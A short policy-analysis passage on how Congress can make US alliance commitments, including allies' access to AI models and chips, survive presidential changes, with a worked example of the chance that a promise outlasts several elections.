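Congress can do more when it writes a limit into a bill that the president needs. A Republican Congress passed the annual defence act of December 2025, which restricts cuts in American forces below 76,000 in Europe and 28,500 in South Korea, so support for the alliances does not depend on the Democrats. But the restriction covers only troop numbers, and eight months later Trump reduced military exercises in South Korea instead. Similarly, a law that protected allies' access to the models might still let a president delay their chip deliveries.

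Later elections are the harder problem for the allies. Suppose each presidential election has a 30% chance of bringing in someone who would abandon a joint project. A promise made in 2027 would then have about a one in three chance of surviving the elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. If a bipartisan law made leaving so difficult that the chance of abandonment fell to 10% each time, the promise would have a 73% chance of surviving all three. The 2026 result makes such a law a little easier to pass, but the law would need enough Republican support to last after the Democrats lose their majority.
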